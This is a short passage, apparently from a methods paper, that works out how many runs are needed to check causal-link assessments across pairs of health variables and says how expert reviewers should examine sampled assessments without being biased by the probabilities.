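Four versions with 20 runs each make 80 runs per claim. The seven health variables form 42 ordered pairs, which would take 3,360 runs, and 20 variables would take 30,400. Running the full check makes sense only where the statistic changes a decision, for example by moving a link from "forced" to "forbidden". Takayama and colleagues point out that expert review has the same problem, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables.

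The experts should read a sample of the assessments before they see the probabilities. Otherwise they can easily find a reason for any result, as may have happened with the two assessments that led to 0.049 and 0.983. They need to know statistics as well as the subject. Takayama and colleagues judged that neither text contained a critical medical error, yet both accepted an implausibly large coefficient.
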